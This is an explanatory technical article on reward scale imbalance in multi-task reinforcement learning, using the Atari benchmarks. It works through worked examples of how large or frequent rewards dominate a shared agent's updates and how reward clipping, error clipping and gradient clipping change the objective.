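# Reward scale imbalance in multi-task reinforcement learning and how reward clipping distorts the goal

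## What do rewards, returns and values mean, and how far apart are they in different tasks?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards instead of worked examples. The program tries actions and shifts towards the behaviour that earned more reward. In multi-task reinforcement learning, one program learns several tasks together, and their rewards are seldom on the same scale. For example, one task may give a single point for a success and another a thousand. The usual learning rules respond to the raw size of these numbers, so a task with large or frequent rewards influences the program more than a task with small or rare ones. This problem is called reward scale imbalance, and much of the research on it uses games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. The common remedy in that research has been reward clipping, which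 limits every reward to the range from -1 to 1 before learning and so changes the goal.

### Rewards, returns and values

The *agent* is the learning program, and its *environment* is whatever it acts on. At each time step, the agent observes the current situation, or *state*, and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a number, the *reward*. A *task* is one environment with its own rewards, such as one Atari game. The agent's *policy* gives the probability that it picks each action in each state.

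A single reward is a poor guide to good play, because an action may pay off much later. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that feedback about an action may arrive only after thousands of time steps. Agents therefore aim at the *return*, which adds up all the rewards that follow a given moment and gives later ones less weight:

G = r1 + γ·r2 + γ²·r3 + ...

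Here r1 is the next reward, r2 the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and the remaining rewards are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 5, the return is 0.81 × 10 + 0.6561 × 5, or about 11.4. One step later the remaining rewards are 0, 10, 0 and 5, and the return is about 12.6. Multiplying that by 0.9 and adding the first reward, 0, gives 11.4 again. A return always equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state, and most learning rules in the field use this fact.

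Atari research usually uses a discount factor of 0.99, which greatly reduces the weight of rewards only seconds away. An agent that acts on every fourth frame of a game running at 60 frames a second makes 15 decisions a second, so a reward ten seconds away counts for about 22% of its value. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) call such agents "fairly myopic" because they optimise only what happens within a dozen or so seconds. Researchers nevertheless judge the agents on the undiscounted game score. According to Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, agents generally reach higher scores when they train on the discounted sum, so the mismatch between training and evaluation has persisted.

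The *value* of a state is the average return the agent would get by starting there and following a given policy. The value of an action in a state is the average return after taking that action and then following the policy. Nobody knows these values in advance, so the agent has to learn a *value estimate*, which a neural network produces in all the systems discussed here.

### Two kinds of learner

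Q-learning works with action values alone. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, with an occasional random move so that it keeps discovering alternatives. After each step it knows the reward r that it received and the new state s′, and it can form a better-informed guess at the return:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

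The maximum is over all actions a′ available in the next state. The estimate for the old state then moves part of the way towards this *target*. If the current estimate is 5, the reward is 2, the best estimate in the next state is 6, and γ is 0.9, the target is 2 + 0.9 × 6 = 7.4 and the error is 2.4. With a step size of 0.1 and a simple table of values, the estimate rises to 5.24.

Atari games have far too many states for a table, so a network with adjustable weights θ computes the estimates, and each update changes the weights:

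θ ← θ + α · (target − Q(s, a)) · ∇Q(s, a)

The step size is α, and the gradient ∇Q(s, a) gives the direction to move the weights to raise this estimate. The formula multiplies the gradient by the error, so the size of the rewards affects the size of the learning steps.

The deep Q-network, or DQN, of Mnih and colleagues is Q-learning of this kind. Its network takes the last four frames of the screen as input, so that movement is visible, and has one output for each action. The agent stores its experience in a large memory and trains on random samples from it, because consecutive frames are too similar to learn from well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) describes the target network, a second copy of the network that was added in the 2015 version of DQN. This copy computes the targets and stays fixed between refreshes, which happen every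 10,000 steps in the standard settings. Without it, every update to the network would also shift the targets.

DQN is known to overestimate the values of actions. If three actions are all worth 10 but are estimated at 9, 10 and 11, the errors average to zero, but the maximum is 11, and this overestimate feeds into the targets for earlier states. Double DQN changes only how the maximum is computed. The current network picks the action with the highest estimated value, and the target network supplies the value of that action. Across 49 games, this raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7% of a human tester's, on the scale explained below.

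Actor-critic methods learn a policy directly. The network has two kinds of output: probabilities for the actions (the actor) and an estimate v(s) of the value of the current state (the critic). The agent plays for a while and compares the return it obtained with v(s), which acts as a *baseline*. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, write the change in the policy's weights as proportional to

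(G − v(s)) · ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action taken. With a baseline of 10 and a return of 12, the action becomes more likely, with strength 2. With a return of 7 it becomes less likely, with strength 3. The difference between return and baseline is an estimate of the *advantage*: how much better things went than expected. The critic learns from the same play, by moving v(s) towards the return. In practice the agent doesn't wait for the game to end. It adds up the rewards over a limited number of steps and uses the value estimate in place of the remainder.

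Hessel and colleagues use the actor-critic system IMPALA, in which many copies of the agent play at once and send stretches of 100 steps to one central learner. Both actor-critic methods and the DQN family remain current, and a recent textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), devotes its core chapters to them.

### The Atari games as a test bed

Developers wrote more than 500 games for the Atari 2600. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced software that runs the games in an emulator and presents each one as a reinforcement learning task. The agent gets a screen of 160 by 210 pixels and chooses among 18 joystick actions. The reward is typically the change in score from one frame to the next. Machado and colleagues say the platform's main attractions are that the games vary a good deal, people find them hard, and their designers weren't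 trying to promote a learning method. But they add that in some games an agent can pile up points by circling through small rewards while neglecting what a human player would regard as the main goal.

The first DQN paper used seven games, and the 2015 version used 49. The Double DQN paper added eight more, and the resulting 57 became a standard set. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) still used it to test a successor to Double DQN. Double DQN trains only one value function, so its two estimates stay correlated and some overestimation persists. The successor trains two value functions, and it did better than Double DQN on 47 of the 57 games.

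Raw scores from different games don't compare. Researchers therefore rescale each one so that random play counts as 0% and a human tester as 100%:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

In Pong, a table-tennis game, the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. Random play gets -20.7, the human tester in van Hasselt and colleagues' Double DQN paper got 9.3, and DQN got 18.9. DQN's improvement over random play is therefore (18.9 + 20.7) / (9.3 + 20.7) = 39.6 / 30, or 132%, of the human's. The table below covers Pong and five other games, with figures from the same paper.

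| Game | Random play | Human tester | DQN | DQN, human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | -20.7 | 9.3 | 18.9 | 132.0% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,707.9% |
| Bowling | 23.1 | 154.8 | 42.4 | 14.7% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 15,693.4 | 2,311.0 | 13.0% |
| Crazy Climber | 10,780.5 | 35,410.5 | 114,103.3 | 419.5% |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 1,787.6 | 2.5% |

Human-normalised scores can mislead when the human tester beat random play by only a few points. In Boxing the gap was about four points, so a modest lead in points becomes a percentage in the thousands. A few such games can dominate an average, so most papers report the median over all games. The percentages also depend on the human tester. The 2016 study by van Hasselt and colleagues uses a different set of human scores, and its tester reached only 6,951.6 points in Ms. Pac-Man. Measured against that score, DQN's 2,311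 points would come to 30% instead of 13%. Normalised scores from two papers are comparable only if the reference scores and the playing time match.

Researchers also normalise the *scores* they report. They do this after training, so it doesn't change the rewards the agent learns from, which come from the game or the clipping rule.

### One algorithm for many games, or one agent for many games

"An agent that plays 57 Atari games" can mean 57 separately trained networks or one network trained on every game. DQN and Double DQN each use one algorithm with fixed settings, but researchers train a new network for each game. Hessel and colleagues train a single network on all 57 games at once. Its policy isn't told which game it is playing and has to infer this from the screen and the early rewards. In *Preserving Outputs Precisely while Adaptively Rescaling Targets*, van Hasselt and Hessel (2018)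 contrast the many expert agents of earlier work with the single general agent they want to build.

Differences in reward scale cause trouble even when each game has its own network. The games share no weights, so one with huge rewards can't crowd out one with tiny rewards as it can in a shared network, but they do share a step size. When van Hasselt and colleagues ran Double DQN without clipping on the 57 games in their 2016 study, the typical gradient size differed between games by more than six orders of magnitude, even after they excluded the most extreme 5% of games. A step size small enough for the largest gradients barely changes the network's weights on the games with the smallest.

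When one network learns all the games, that problem remains and a second one appears. The games share weights and compete for the network's limited capacity, so those with the largest updates influence the network most. Tuning the step size for each game would solve the first problem for the 57 specialists, though it would take more work and weaken the claim to generality. Tuning the step size of a single network wouldn't fix the imbalance, because it scales every game's updates by the same factor.

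### What sets the return scale

Pong gives a reward of -1, 0 or 1 at each step. Van Hasselt and Hessel point out that an agent in Ms. Pac-Man can collect hundreds or thousands of points in one step. A task's *reward scale* is the typical size of its individual rewards, and by this measure alone the two games differ by two or three orders of magnitude.

The learning rules, however, use the return or an estimate of it. The typical size of a task's returns, its *return scale*, depends as much on *reward density*, or how often the task gives a nonzero reward, as on the size of each reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a task that gives a reward of 1 at every step has a return of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, while a task that gives the same reward only at every hundredth step has a return that averages 1.

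The size of the returns also depends on the agent's skill. Random play in Ms. Pac-Man earns about 307 points, while the human tester in the Double DQN paper earned about 15,700, some fifty times as many, under the same scoring rules. In Pong, returns go from negative to positive as the agent improves, because a beginner loses nearly every point and a good agent wins nearly every one. Hessel and colleagues tracked the running average of the returns while one agent learned all 57 games from their original rewards. The average rose past 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never exceeded 15 in Bowling. In Crazy Climber and Q*bert, it also changed by several orders of magnitude during training. If a researcher had measured each game's return scale at the start and divided by it, those scales would soon have been wrong.

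## Why does an agent trained on many tasks favour those with large or frequent rewards?

An agent can favour a high-scoring task for two reasons. First, its objective may weight points from every game equally, so a high-scoring game contributes more to the total. Second, its learning rules change the network more when returns are larger, whether or not the researcher intends this. An agent that neglects Pong may therefore be pursuing its objective correctly or learning badly.

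### What the objective counts

The usual objective is the sum or average of the expected returns from all tasks, and both rank policies in the same order. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (Joshi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal of its simulated robots this way.

Suppose an agent is trained to maximise its total score across Pong and a game in which it already scores 100,000 points. A 1% improvement in the high-scoring game adds 1,000 points. Pong ends when one side reaches 21, so the worst and best possible scores are only 42 points apart. If the agent has to choose, it gains about 24 times as much from the 1% improvement as from mastering Pong from scratch. Discounting changes the amounts but doesn't remove the imbalance.

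Human-normalised scores reverse the ranking. With the reference scores given earlier, 1,000 points in Crazy Climber are worth about 4 percentage points, while 42 points in Pong are worth 140. Researchers who train an agent on summed points and then report human-normalised scores are evaluating it on a different objective from the one it was trained to maximise.

### How updates grow with the return

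The policy update shown earlier and the matching update for the critic have a factor in common:

change in the value weights ∝ (G − v(s)) · ∇v(s)

change in the policy weights ∝ (G − v(s)) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Suppose a researcher multiplies every reward in a task by 100. The returns grow by a factor of 100, and once the critic has learned the new values, so do v(s) and the difference between the two. Both updates therefore depend linearly on the return scale, as Hessel and colleagues point out. Q-learning has the same property because its update contains the error, target − Q(s, a).

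Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant makes the policy's updates larger. Nothing offsets this, because the best policy stays the same and its probabilities still lie between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, using a standard softmax over two adjustable preferences and a step size of 0.01. If one action turns out 2 points better than the baseline, its probability rises from 50% to 50.5%. If the rewards are 100 times as large, this advantage is 200 points and the probability jumps to 88%. After that one lucky outcome, the agent will seldom try the other action.

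In the value network, the layers below the output show even steeper growth. Such a network typically ends in a linear layer, v(s) = w · h(s) + b, where h(s) is the output of the last hidden layer and w holds the output weights. The update then splits into two parts:

change in the output weights ∝ (G − v(s)) · h(s)

change in the lower weights ∝ (G − v(s)) · w · ∇h(s)

The update to the output weights grows linearly with the targets. Van Hasselt and colleagues consider this appropriate, because values 100 times as large need output weights 100 times as large. But the update to the lower layers contains the error multiplied by the output weights w, and both grow with the targets, so multiplying the targets by 100 multiplies this update by 10,000. The researchers see no good reason for the lower layers to depend on the targets' size at all, since the output weights already provide the scaling.

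This quadratic growth appears only after the output weights have adapted. At the start of training they are equally small in every task, so the update grows linearly with reward scale.

In an example with two tasks, task A has returns of 1 and task B has returns of 100. Each task has its own output weight, and both tasks share the layer below. For simplicity, h(s) and its gradient both equal 1. Both output weights start at 0.01 and later reach 0.9 for A and 90 for B, when both estimates are then 10% too low. The table gives the size of each update before multiplication by the step size.

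| Stage | Weights updated | Task A | Task B | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Output weight | 0.99 | 99.99 | 101 times |
| Start | Shared layer | 0.0099 | 0.9999 | 101 times |
| Later | Output weight | 0.1 | 10 | 100 times |
| Later | Shared layer | 0.09 | 900 | 10,000 times |

No single step size suits both tasks at the later stage. With a step size of 0.0001, one update to the shared layer raises task B's estimate by 8.1, which removes 81% of its error. The corresponding update for task A removes about 0.008% of its error. Tripling the step size would make task B's estimate overshoot and increase its error, while task A's estimate would still hardly change. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) similarly compares a language-model task whose gradients are 5.7 times as large as the others' to one trained at 5.7 times the learning rate.

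The ratio of 10,000 depends on each task having its own output weight. If all tasks share one value output, they also share w, so their updates to the lower layers differ by a factor closer to 100, the ratio of their errors. A network that uses different hidden features for different games will fall somewhere in between.

### Frequent rewards and growing skill

A task can have large returns without any large rewards. In the earlier example, a reward of 1 at every step gave a return of 100, and the same reward at every hundredth step gave an average return of 1. These returns match the scales of tasks B and A above. Reward clipping would change neither task in the example, because no reward exceeds 1.

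The gap between the updates narrows once the critic has learned the average return. A reward that arrives at every step soon produces no error, and therefore no update. Suppose that rewards of 1 arrive at random, on half of all steps in one task and on one step in a hundred in another. The average returns are 50 and 1, but the standard deviations of the returns are about 3.5 and 0.7, so the remaining errors differ by a factor of about 5. If each task has its own output weights, those weights still differ by a factor of 50, so updates to the lower layers are about 250 times as large for the task with frequent rewards.

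Returns also grow with the agent's skill, which can create a feedback loop. As the agent improves at a game, the updates from that game get larger and adapt more of the shared network to it, so the agent improves further. Meanwhile, the network learns very little from a game in which the agent has never scored, because the targets are near zero. The loop weakens when the agent's skill levels off and the value estimates catch up. It's also weaker in Pong, where a beginner's losses are as large as an expert's wins.

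Making every task's updates the same size wouldn't be enough to teach an agent a task whose rewards it rarely finds. Joshi and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on 20 kinds of obstacle course with sparse rewards. On the harder courses, it covered 54.5% of the route on average. Three methods that adjust the tasks' gradients raised that average by at most 1.5 percentage points. Starting the robot on easy courses and increasing the difficulty as it improved raised the average to 68.1%.

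### Why Adam doesn't restore the balance

Adam, a common optimiser for neural networks, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides that weight's step by the square root of the average. Multiplying every gradient by 100 therefore leaves Adam's steps almost unchanged, but this may not solve the problem.

Adam's rescaling does help when each task has its own network. In a shared network, however, Adam rescales the combined gradient without changing each task's share of it. Suppose task A contributes 1 to the gradient of a shared weight and task B contributes −100, for a sum of −99. If a gradient of this size is typical, Adam divides it by about 99, and the weight takes a full step in the direction that suits task B. The division shrinks task A's contribution to about 0.01 and task B's to about −1.01, so task B's is still 100 times as large.

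Alternating batches between the tasks changes little. The average squared gradient is then about (1 + 10,000) / 2, and its square root is about 71. Task A's steps have a relative size of 0.014 and task B's a size of 1.4. Equalising them would require separate statistics for each task, but Adam keeps one set for each weight. The exception is any weight that only one task uses, such as a task's own output weight, because its statistics reflect that task alone.

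A small experiment by van Hasselt and colleagues is consistent with this argument. They trained a network to output the value of a binary number. Most examples were between 0 and 1,023, but every thousandth was 65,535. Plain gradient descent did best with a small step size, about 0.0003, which limited the damage from the rare large targets. At that step size, it made hardly any progress on the smaller numbers in between. RMSprop, which also scales its steps using a running average of squared gradients, gave very similar results. This was a supervised problem with a single output, so it's only an analogy for an agent that learns several games.

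### When the imbalance does lasting harm

Larger updates for one task don't necessarily harm learning on another. If the tasks share no weights, each network can have its own step size. Sharing weights can also be harmless if the network is large enough to solve every task and trains for long enough, because a weighted sum of squared errors reaches zero when every task's error is zero, however the tasks are weighted. Similarly, a single policy that plays every game as well as possible maximises the sum of the scores, even when one game supplies nearly all the points.

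An agent with limited capacity has to compromise between tasks. Suppose a shared weight should be 1 for task A and 0 for task B. If the two tasks' squared errors count equally, the best compromise is 0.5. If task B's error counts 10,000 times as much, the best compromise is about 0.0001, and further training won't improve it for task A.

Limited training time can do harm even when the tasks require no compromise. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng et al., 2026) demonstrates this for a related fault, a shared baseline that fits none of the environments. In its simplest example, an agent chooses among three actions without knowing which of two environments it is in. The rewards for these actions are 1, 0.9 and 0.8 in one environment and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in the other, so the first action is best in both.

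An agent that chooses at random gets an average reward of 0.9 in the richer environment and 0.2 in the poorer one. A critic that can't distinguish the two learns a baseline of 0.55. In the poorer environment, the best action gives a reward of 0.4, which is below the baseline, so the update makes that action less likely. In the richer environment, even the worst action gives 0.8, so the update makes it more likely.

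These errors cancel on average, and Liu and colleagues proved that, at any fixed step size, the agent eventually settles on the best action whether the environments share a baseline or each has its own. Across 4,000 paired runs, however, agents with the two kinds of baseline had sharply different policies after 100 updates. Liu and colleagues also tested 16 video games with automatically generated levels, where giving the critic a separate output for each environment raised the overall normalised return on unseen levels by 40.8%. With returns of 1 and 100, a shared baseline would be 50.5 and much less accurate. An Atari critic is less prone to this error because the screen usually shows which game it is.

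Giving each task its own output layer doesn't always help. In tests by Joshi and colleagues on Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, separate output layers raised the success rate on 50 tasks from 63.3% to 74.0% but brought no gain on a subset of ten, perhaps because the shared network already had enough capacity for them.

Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence about capacity in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*. They trained one agent on nine movement tasks for a simulated humanoid and varied the size of its value network. Gradients from different tasks conflicted less often in larger networks. They attribute about 60% of their method's improvement to the larger network, which also used normalisation layers to keep training stable. Enlarging an ordinary network without those layers made performance worse, so additional weights help only if the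 agent can train them.

A modest difference in reward scale may do no visible damage. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one critic to learn values for several versions of a reward, and warns that the versions with larger rewards can dominate a critic trained on squared errors. But most of the versions tested stayed close to the original scale, and training was no less stable than usual. The gains were again greater with larger networks.

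### What gradient measurements show

The spread of more than six orders of magnitude mentioned earlier is for Double DQN with the true rewards. In the same 2016 study, van Hasselt and colleagues also ran Double DQN on the 57 games with clipped rewards, and with the true rewards plus PopArt, which normalises the targets by their running mean and spread. For each game, they took the median gradient size over training. The table compares how far these medians differed between games, again without the most extreme 5%.

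| Version of Double DQN | Spread of median gradient sizes |
|---|---|
| True rewards | more than six orders of magnitude |
| Clipped rewards and errors | almost four orders of magnitude |
| True rewards with PopArt | less than two orders of magnitude, roughly from 1 to 20 |

If updates grow with the square of the targets, a thousandfold difference in return scale is enough to make updates differ by six orders of magnitude. The spread under clipping is more surprising, because that version clipped both rewards and errors to between -1 and 1. Large individual rewards can't explain the remaining spread, but differences in reward density and in the agent's skill probably explain part of it.

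Each game had its own network in this experiment, so the figures don't show how much each game would contribute to a shared agent's updates. A shared agent may play a game worse than a specialist does, which lowers its returns there, and its output weights adapt to a different mix of values. Gradient size also doesn't indicate direction, and large gradients largely cancel out if they point in opposite directions from one update to the next. The measurement does show that the same learning rule produces gradients of very different sizes across games, and that clipping removes only part of the difference.

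*Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning* (2025), a study of image tasks, found no apparent correlation between the size of a task's gradients when a network learned it alone and their size when the network learned it with others. It also found that keeping the tasks' gradients at similar sizes during joint training reduced the imbalance.

Nauman and colleagues measured how much gradient size varied between the nine humanoid tasks at the end of training a shared agent, using the standard deviation divided by the mean. With a squared-error loss and unnormalised rewards, gradient size varied substantially between tasks, as did the value loss and the randomness of the policy. Normalising each task's rewards reduced the variation only partly. These measures became much more even across tasks when the network also predicted values as categories.

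The imbalance arose even though the score that counts as success is similar in all nine tasks, between 700 and 1,200. Random behaviour earns about 2 points in the running task and 273 in the crawling task, so their returns differ by a factor of more than 100 at the start of training.

The measure used by Nauman and colleagues doesn't show which task dominates. If one of nine tasks had a gradient of size 10 and the other eight had gradients of size 1, the standard deviation would be 1.4 times the mean, and the one task would account for 56% of the summed gradient sizes. A ratio of 1.4 could also come from two or three tasks with moderately large gradients.

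Joshi and colleagues compared the directions of different tasks' gradients in a shared agent on Meta-World. They found the strongest conflicts in the critic and no similar conflicts in the policy. When they replaced the critic's estimates with the returns from complete episodes, success on the 50 tasks rose from 63.3% to 74.5%. These results fit the derivation above, in which update size grows fastest in the value network, but gradients can also conflict between tasks with equal returns.

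Conflict between tasks' gradients and dominance by one task need different remedies. *Injecting Imbalance Sensitivity for Multi-Task Learning* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that research has concentrated on conflict and neglected the possibly larger effect of dominance. Some of the results on 50 Meta-World tasks support this. PCGrad, which removes the conflicting part of each task's gradient, reached 59.7%, no better than the unmodified agent's 63.3%. FAMO, which adjusts the weight of each task during training, reached 74.5%. On ten tasks, PCGrad and FAMO did not clearly differ.

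Such results are hard to compare across papers because the rewards have changed. *Meta-World+* (2025) reports that earlier studies used two sets of reward functions with different scales for each task.

Training on equal amounts of experience from every task doesn't equalise the updates either. In *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected experience for a humanoid agent on a balanced schedule so that no task would lack data. They still considered differing reward and value scales a source of instability in shared critics, and had their network predict both rewards and values as categories.

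## What does reward clipping do to the goal, and when does it change the best policy?

Reward clipping removes differences in reward scale before the agent learns from the rewards. Mnih and colleagues introduced it with the first DQN in 2013 because scores varied so much between their seven games. During training, they changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to -1, and left rewards of 0 unchanged, but they evaluated the agents on the real game scores.

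Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards to limit the size of the errors that drive the updates, which makes it easier to use one learning rate for several games. With a discount factor of 0.99, clipped rewards keep every return between -100 and 100, however large the game's scores. But they warned that clipping might hurt performance, because the agent can no longer tell a large reward from a small one.

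The 2013 rule takes the sign of each reward. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) describes the 2015 version of DQN as cutting rewards off at -1 and 1 instead. Both rules give the same result for whole numbers, which is what Atari scores are, but a reward of 0.2 becomes 1 under the sign rule and stays 0.2 under the cut-off.

The type of clipping also matters outside Atari. Suppose a robot gets 0.2 for each step forward and 1 for reaching its goal. Capping rewards at 1 preserves the difference between them, but replacing each reward with its sign erases it. If the designer multiplies both rewards by 100, capping also erases the difference, because 20 and 100 both become 1. The effect of capping therefore depends on the scale the designer chooses for the rewards.

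### Why multiplying rewards is safe and clipping isn't

Suppose a researcher multiplies every reward in a task by the same positive constant c. The return becomes

c·r1 + γ·c·r2 + γ²·c·r3 + ... = c·G

Every policy's average return changes by the same positive factor c, so the ranking of policies, and therefore the best policy, stays the same.

The same holds for action values. The values under the best policy, written Q*, satisfy

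Q*(s, a) = average of [r + γ · max Q*(s′, a′)]

Multiplying both sides by c shows that c·Q* satisfies this equation for the rewards c·r, so the action with the highest value in each state stays the same. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) uses this fact as the simplest case of its remedy, which compresses values instead of rewards.

The proof works only if every reward in a task is multiplied by the same constant. Clipping multiplies a reward of 10 by 0.1 and a reward of 1,000 by 0.001, so no common constant can be factored out of the sum. The constant can differ between tasks without changing the best policy for any of them, but it changes how much each task influences a shared agent.

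If a task gives only non-negative whole-number rewards, the clipped reward is 1 on every step that earns points and 0 on every other step. The clipped return is then the discounted number of rewarded steps, so the agent optimises the frequency of rewards instead of their sum, as van Hasselt and colleagues put it. If a task also gives negative rewards, the agent maximises the discounted number of rewarded steps minus the discounted number of penalised steps.

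Castro calls the loss of information an aliasing effect. Rewards of 1 and 1,000 look the same to the agent although they may come from very different game states, so he describes the rewards as partially observable. This description holds relative to the original game, but the clipped rewards on their own define an ordinary task with its own best policy. More training or a better algorithm won't repair the distortion, because it only brings the agent closer to the best policy for the clipped task.

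### Three choices under clipping

The table compares the true and clipped rewards of three pairs of options, without discounting.

| Option | Average true reward | Average clipped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Five rewards of 10 | 50 | 5 |
| One reward of 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Gamble: +1 with probability 0.9, -100 with probability 0.1 | -9.1 | +0.8 |
| No gamble | 0 | 0 |
| Bowling throw that hits all ten pins | 10 | 1 |
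| Bowling throw that hits one pin | 1 | 1 |

In the first pair, an agent has time for only one of two routes. Under clipping, it takes the five small rewards and gives up 95% of the points it could have had. It would make the same choice if the single reward were a million, or if the five small rewards were replaced by two rewards of 10. Discounting hardly matters, because five clipped rewards on consecutive steps are still worth 4.9. If the agent had time for both routes, there would be no conflict.

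Clipping turns the gamble from a bad bet into an attractive one. An agent that accepts it 100 times loses 910 points on average, while its clipped total rises by 80. When every outcome is a win or a loss, clipping makes any gamble that wins more often than it loses look worthwhile, however large the losses. Clipping can also make the agent decline a good gamble. A gamble that wins 100 points with probability 0.1 and loses 1 with probability 0.9 gains 9.1 points on average, but its clipped average is -0.8.

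Pohlen and colleagues simplify bowling to a single throw, with one reward for the number of pins hit. Under clipping, any policy that hits at least one pin is optimal, so the agent has no reason to prefer a better throw. When outcomes are uncertain, clipping can make the agent prefer the worse throw. Suppose an ambitious throw hits all ten pins with probability 0.7 and otherwise misses, while a cautious throw always hits exactly one. The ambitious throw averages seven pins, but its average clipped reward is 0.7, compared with 1 for the cautious throw, so the agent chooses the cautious throw.

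This example assumes that all the pins are scored as one reward. If the game added a point for each pin on ten separate steps, the clipped total would be 10 and the agent would aim for all the pins. Each step usually lasts four frames, and the frame-skipping code in *Atari Wrappers*, from the open-source reinforcement learning library Stable-Baselines3, adds up the rewards from those frames. If the sum is then clipped, two rewards within the same four frames count as one.

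Longer steps merge more rewards into one. The Atari agents in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) acted once every 16 frames, or about every quarter of a second, so two rewards 0.1 seconds apart would often fall within the same step. The total reward of an agent trained this way counts the decisions that brought points, which may be fewer than the scoring events in the game.

### When clipping does no harm

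Clipping doesn't change the best policy when all of a task's nonzero rewards have the same size. If every reward is -20, 0 or 20, clipping divides the rewards by 20, and the proof above applies. In Pong, clipping has no effect because the rewards are already -1, 0 and 1.

Clipping can leave the best policy unchanged even when rewards differ in size, provided the agent can't influence their average size. Suppose a game has identical boxes that each hold either 10 or 1,000 points at random. The best policy is to open as many boxes as possible, as early as possible, and an agent trained on clipped rewards learns to do that. When the average size is fixed like this and no rewards are negative, every policy's average true return is the same constant times its average clipped return, even though individual returns vary. If there are also penalties, this holds only if their average size matches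 that of the gains.

The same policy may also happen to be best with and without clipping. For example, a game might give the largest rewards only to players who have already collected all the small ones. But agents seldom reach the best policy, and clipping can still change how imperfect policies rank. An agent that stops improving early or has too little capacity may therefore score lower with clipping, even when the best policy is the same.

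The possible loss has a limit when no reward is negative. Suppose that every nonzero reward in a task is a whole number between m and M. The true return of any policy is then at least m times and at most M times its clipped return. The policy that is best under clipping has at least as high a clipped return as the truly best policy, so

true return of the policy best under clipping ≥ (m / M) × highest possible true return

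If the rewards range from 10 to 20, the agent is guaranteed at least half the reward it could have had. If they range from 10 to 1,000, the guarantee falls to 1%. The first pair of options in the table comes fairly close to that minimum, at 5%. The guarantee depends on the ratio of the largest to the smallest reward *within* a task, so the agent loses nothing to clipping in a game where every success gives a reward of 1,000. The guarantee also disappears once there are penalties. In the gamble, the best available result was 0, and the agent trained on clipped rewards chose a loss.

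### Clipping as a rule of thumb for Atari

Points in an arcade game usually mark some kind of progress, so an agent that scores often tends to get a high score. Van Hasselt and colleagues accept that counting rewards is a good heuristic for Atari, but object that it builds in knowledge of these particular games and won't generalise to other domains.

Clipping can also make the learning signal less noisy. DQN can diverge if its targets vary too much, and Pohlen and colleagues attribute clipping's stabilising effect to the reduced variance of those targets. Suppose each step gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, a reward of 1,000 with probability 0.001, and 0 otherwise. The true reward has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 32, while the clipped reward has a mean of about 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The agent would need around 445 times as much experience to estimate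 the true mean to the same percentage accuracy as the clipped mean.

Clipping reduces noise but distorts the goal. The rare large reward supplies two thirds of the true average but only 0.2% of the clipped one, so the agent learns an accurate estimate of a quantity that barely reflects the main source of points. Whether the lower noise justifies this distortion depends on how much experience is available and whether the agent could learn to reach the large reward at all, since an agent that never will loses little by ignoring it.

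Clipping may also help because Atari agents look only seconds ahead, so an agent that pursues the largest rewards within reach may reduce what it can score later in the game. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that in Time Pilot, the agent trained on clipped rewards scored more in the long run than the one trained on true rewards.

None of this helps in a task where rare, large rewards or penalties decide the outcome. A delivery robot that earns one point for each parcel and loses 100 for each collision faces much the same choice as the gambler in the table.

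### Clipping errors, gradients and policy changes

Researchers also clip other quantities during training, often under similar names. These methods leave the rewards unchanged, but some of them still change the goal.

The 2015 version of DQN also limited *errors* to between -1 and 1. Clipped rewards alone don't guarantee small errors, because returns can still be large. Pohlen and colleagues get the same effect from the Huber loss, which for an error e is

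½·e² if |e| ≤ 1, and |e| − ½ otherwise

The slope of this loss equals the error when the error is small, and stays at 1 or -1 when it is large.

If outcomes are certain, clipping the errors slows learning but doesn't change what the agent eventually learns. The updates continue until the error is zero, so the estimates for the first pair of options end at the correct values, 50 and 1,000. If the estimates are stored in a table and the step size is 0.1, each update changes an estimate by at most 0.1, so an estimate that starts at zero needs about 10,000 updates to reach 1,000.

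Chance makes a difference. Suppose an agent learns the value of the gamble from unclipped rewards but with clipped errors, and its current estimate is q, slightly below 1. A win pulls the estimate up with a strength of 1 − q, and a loss pulls it down with a strength of only 1, although the error is about 100. The pulls balance when

0.9 · (1 − q) = 0.1 · 1

which gives q ≈ 0.89. The true value is -9.1, so the agent would still accept the gamble. A researcher who restores the true rewards but keeps clipping the errors may therefore still train an agent towards the wrong choice. In their comparison runs without clipping, van Hasselt and colleagues removed both limits.

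Gradient clipping acts later in the calculation, typically by limiting the overall length of the gradient from a batch of experience. If the gradient exceeds the limit, clipping shrinks every part of it by the same factor. This can prevent a destructive update but, like Adam's rescaling, leaves each task's share of the gradient unchanged.
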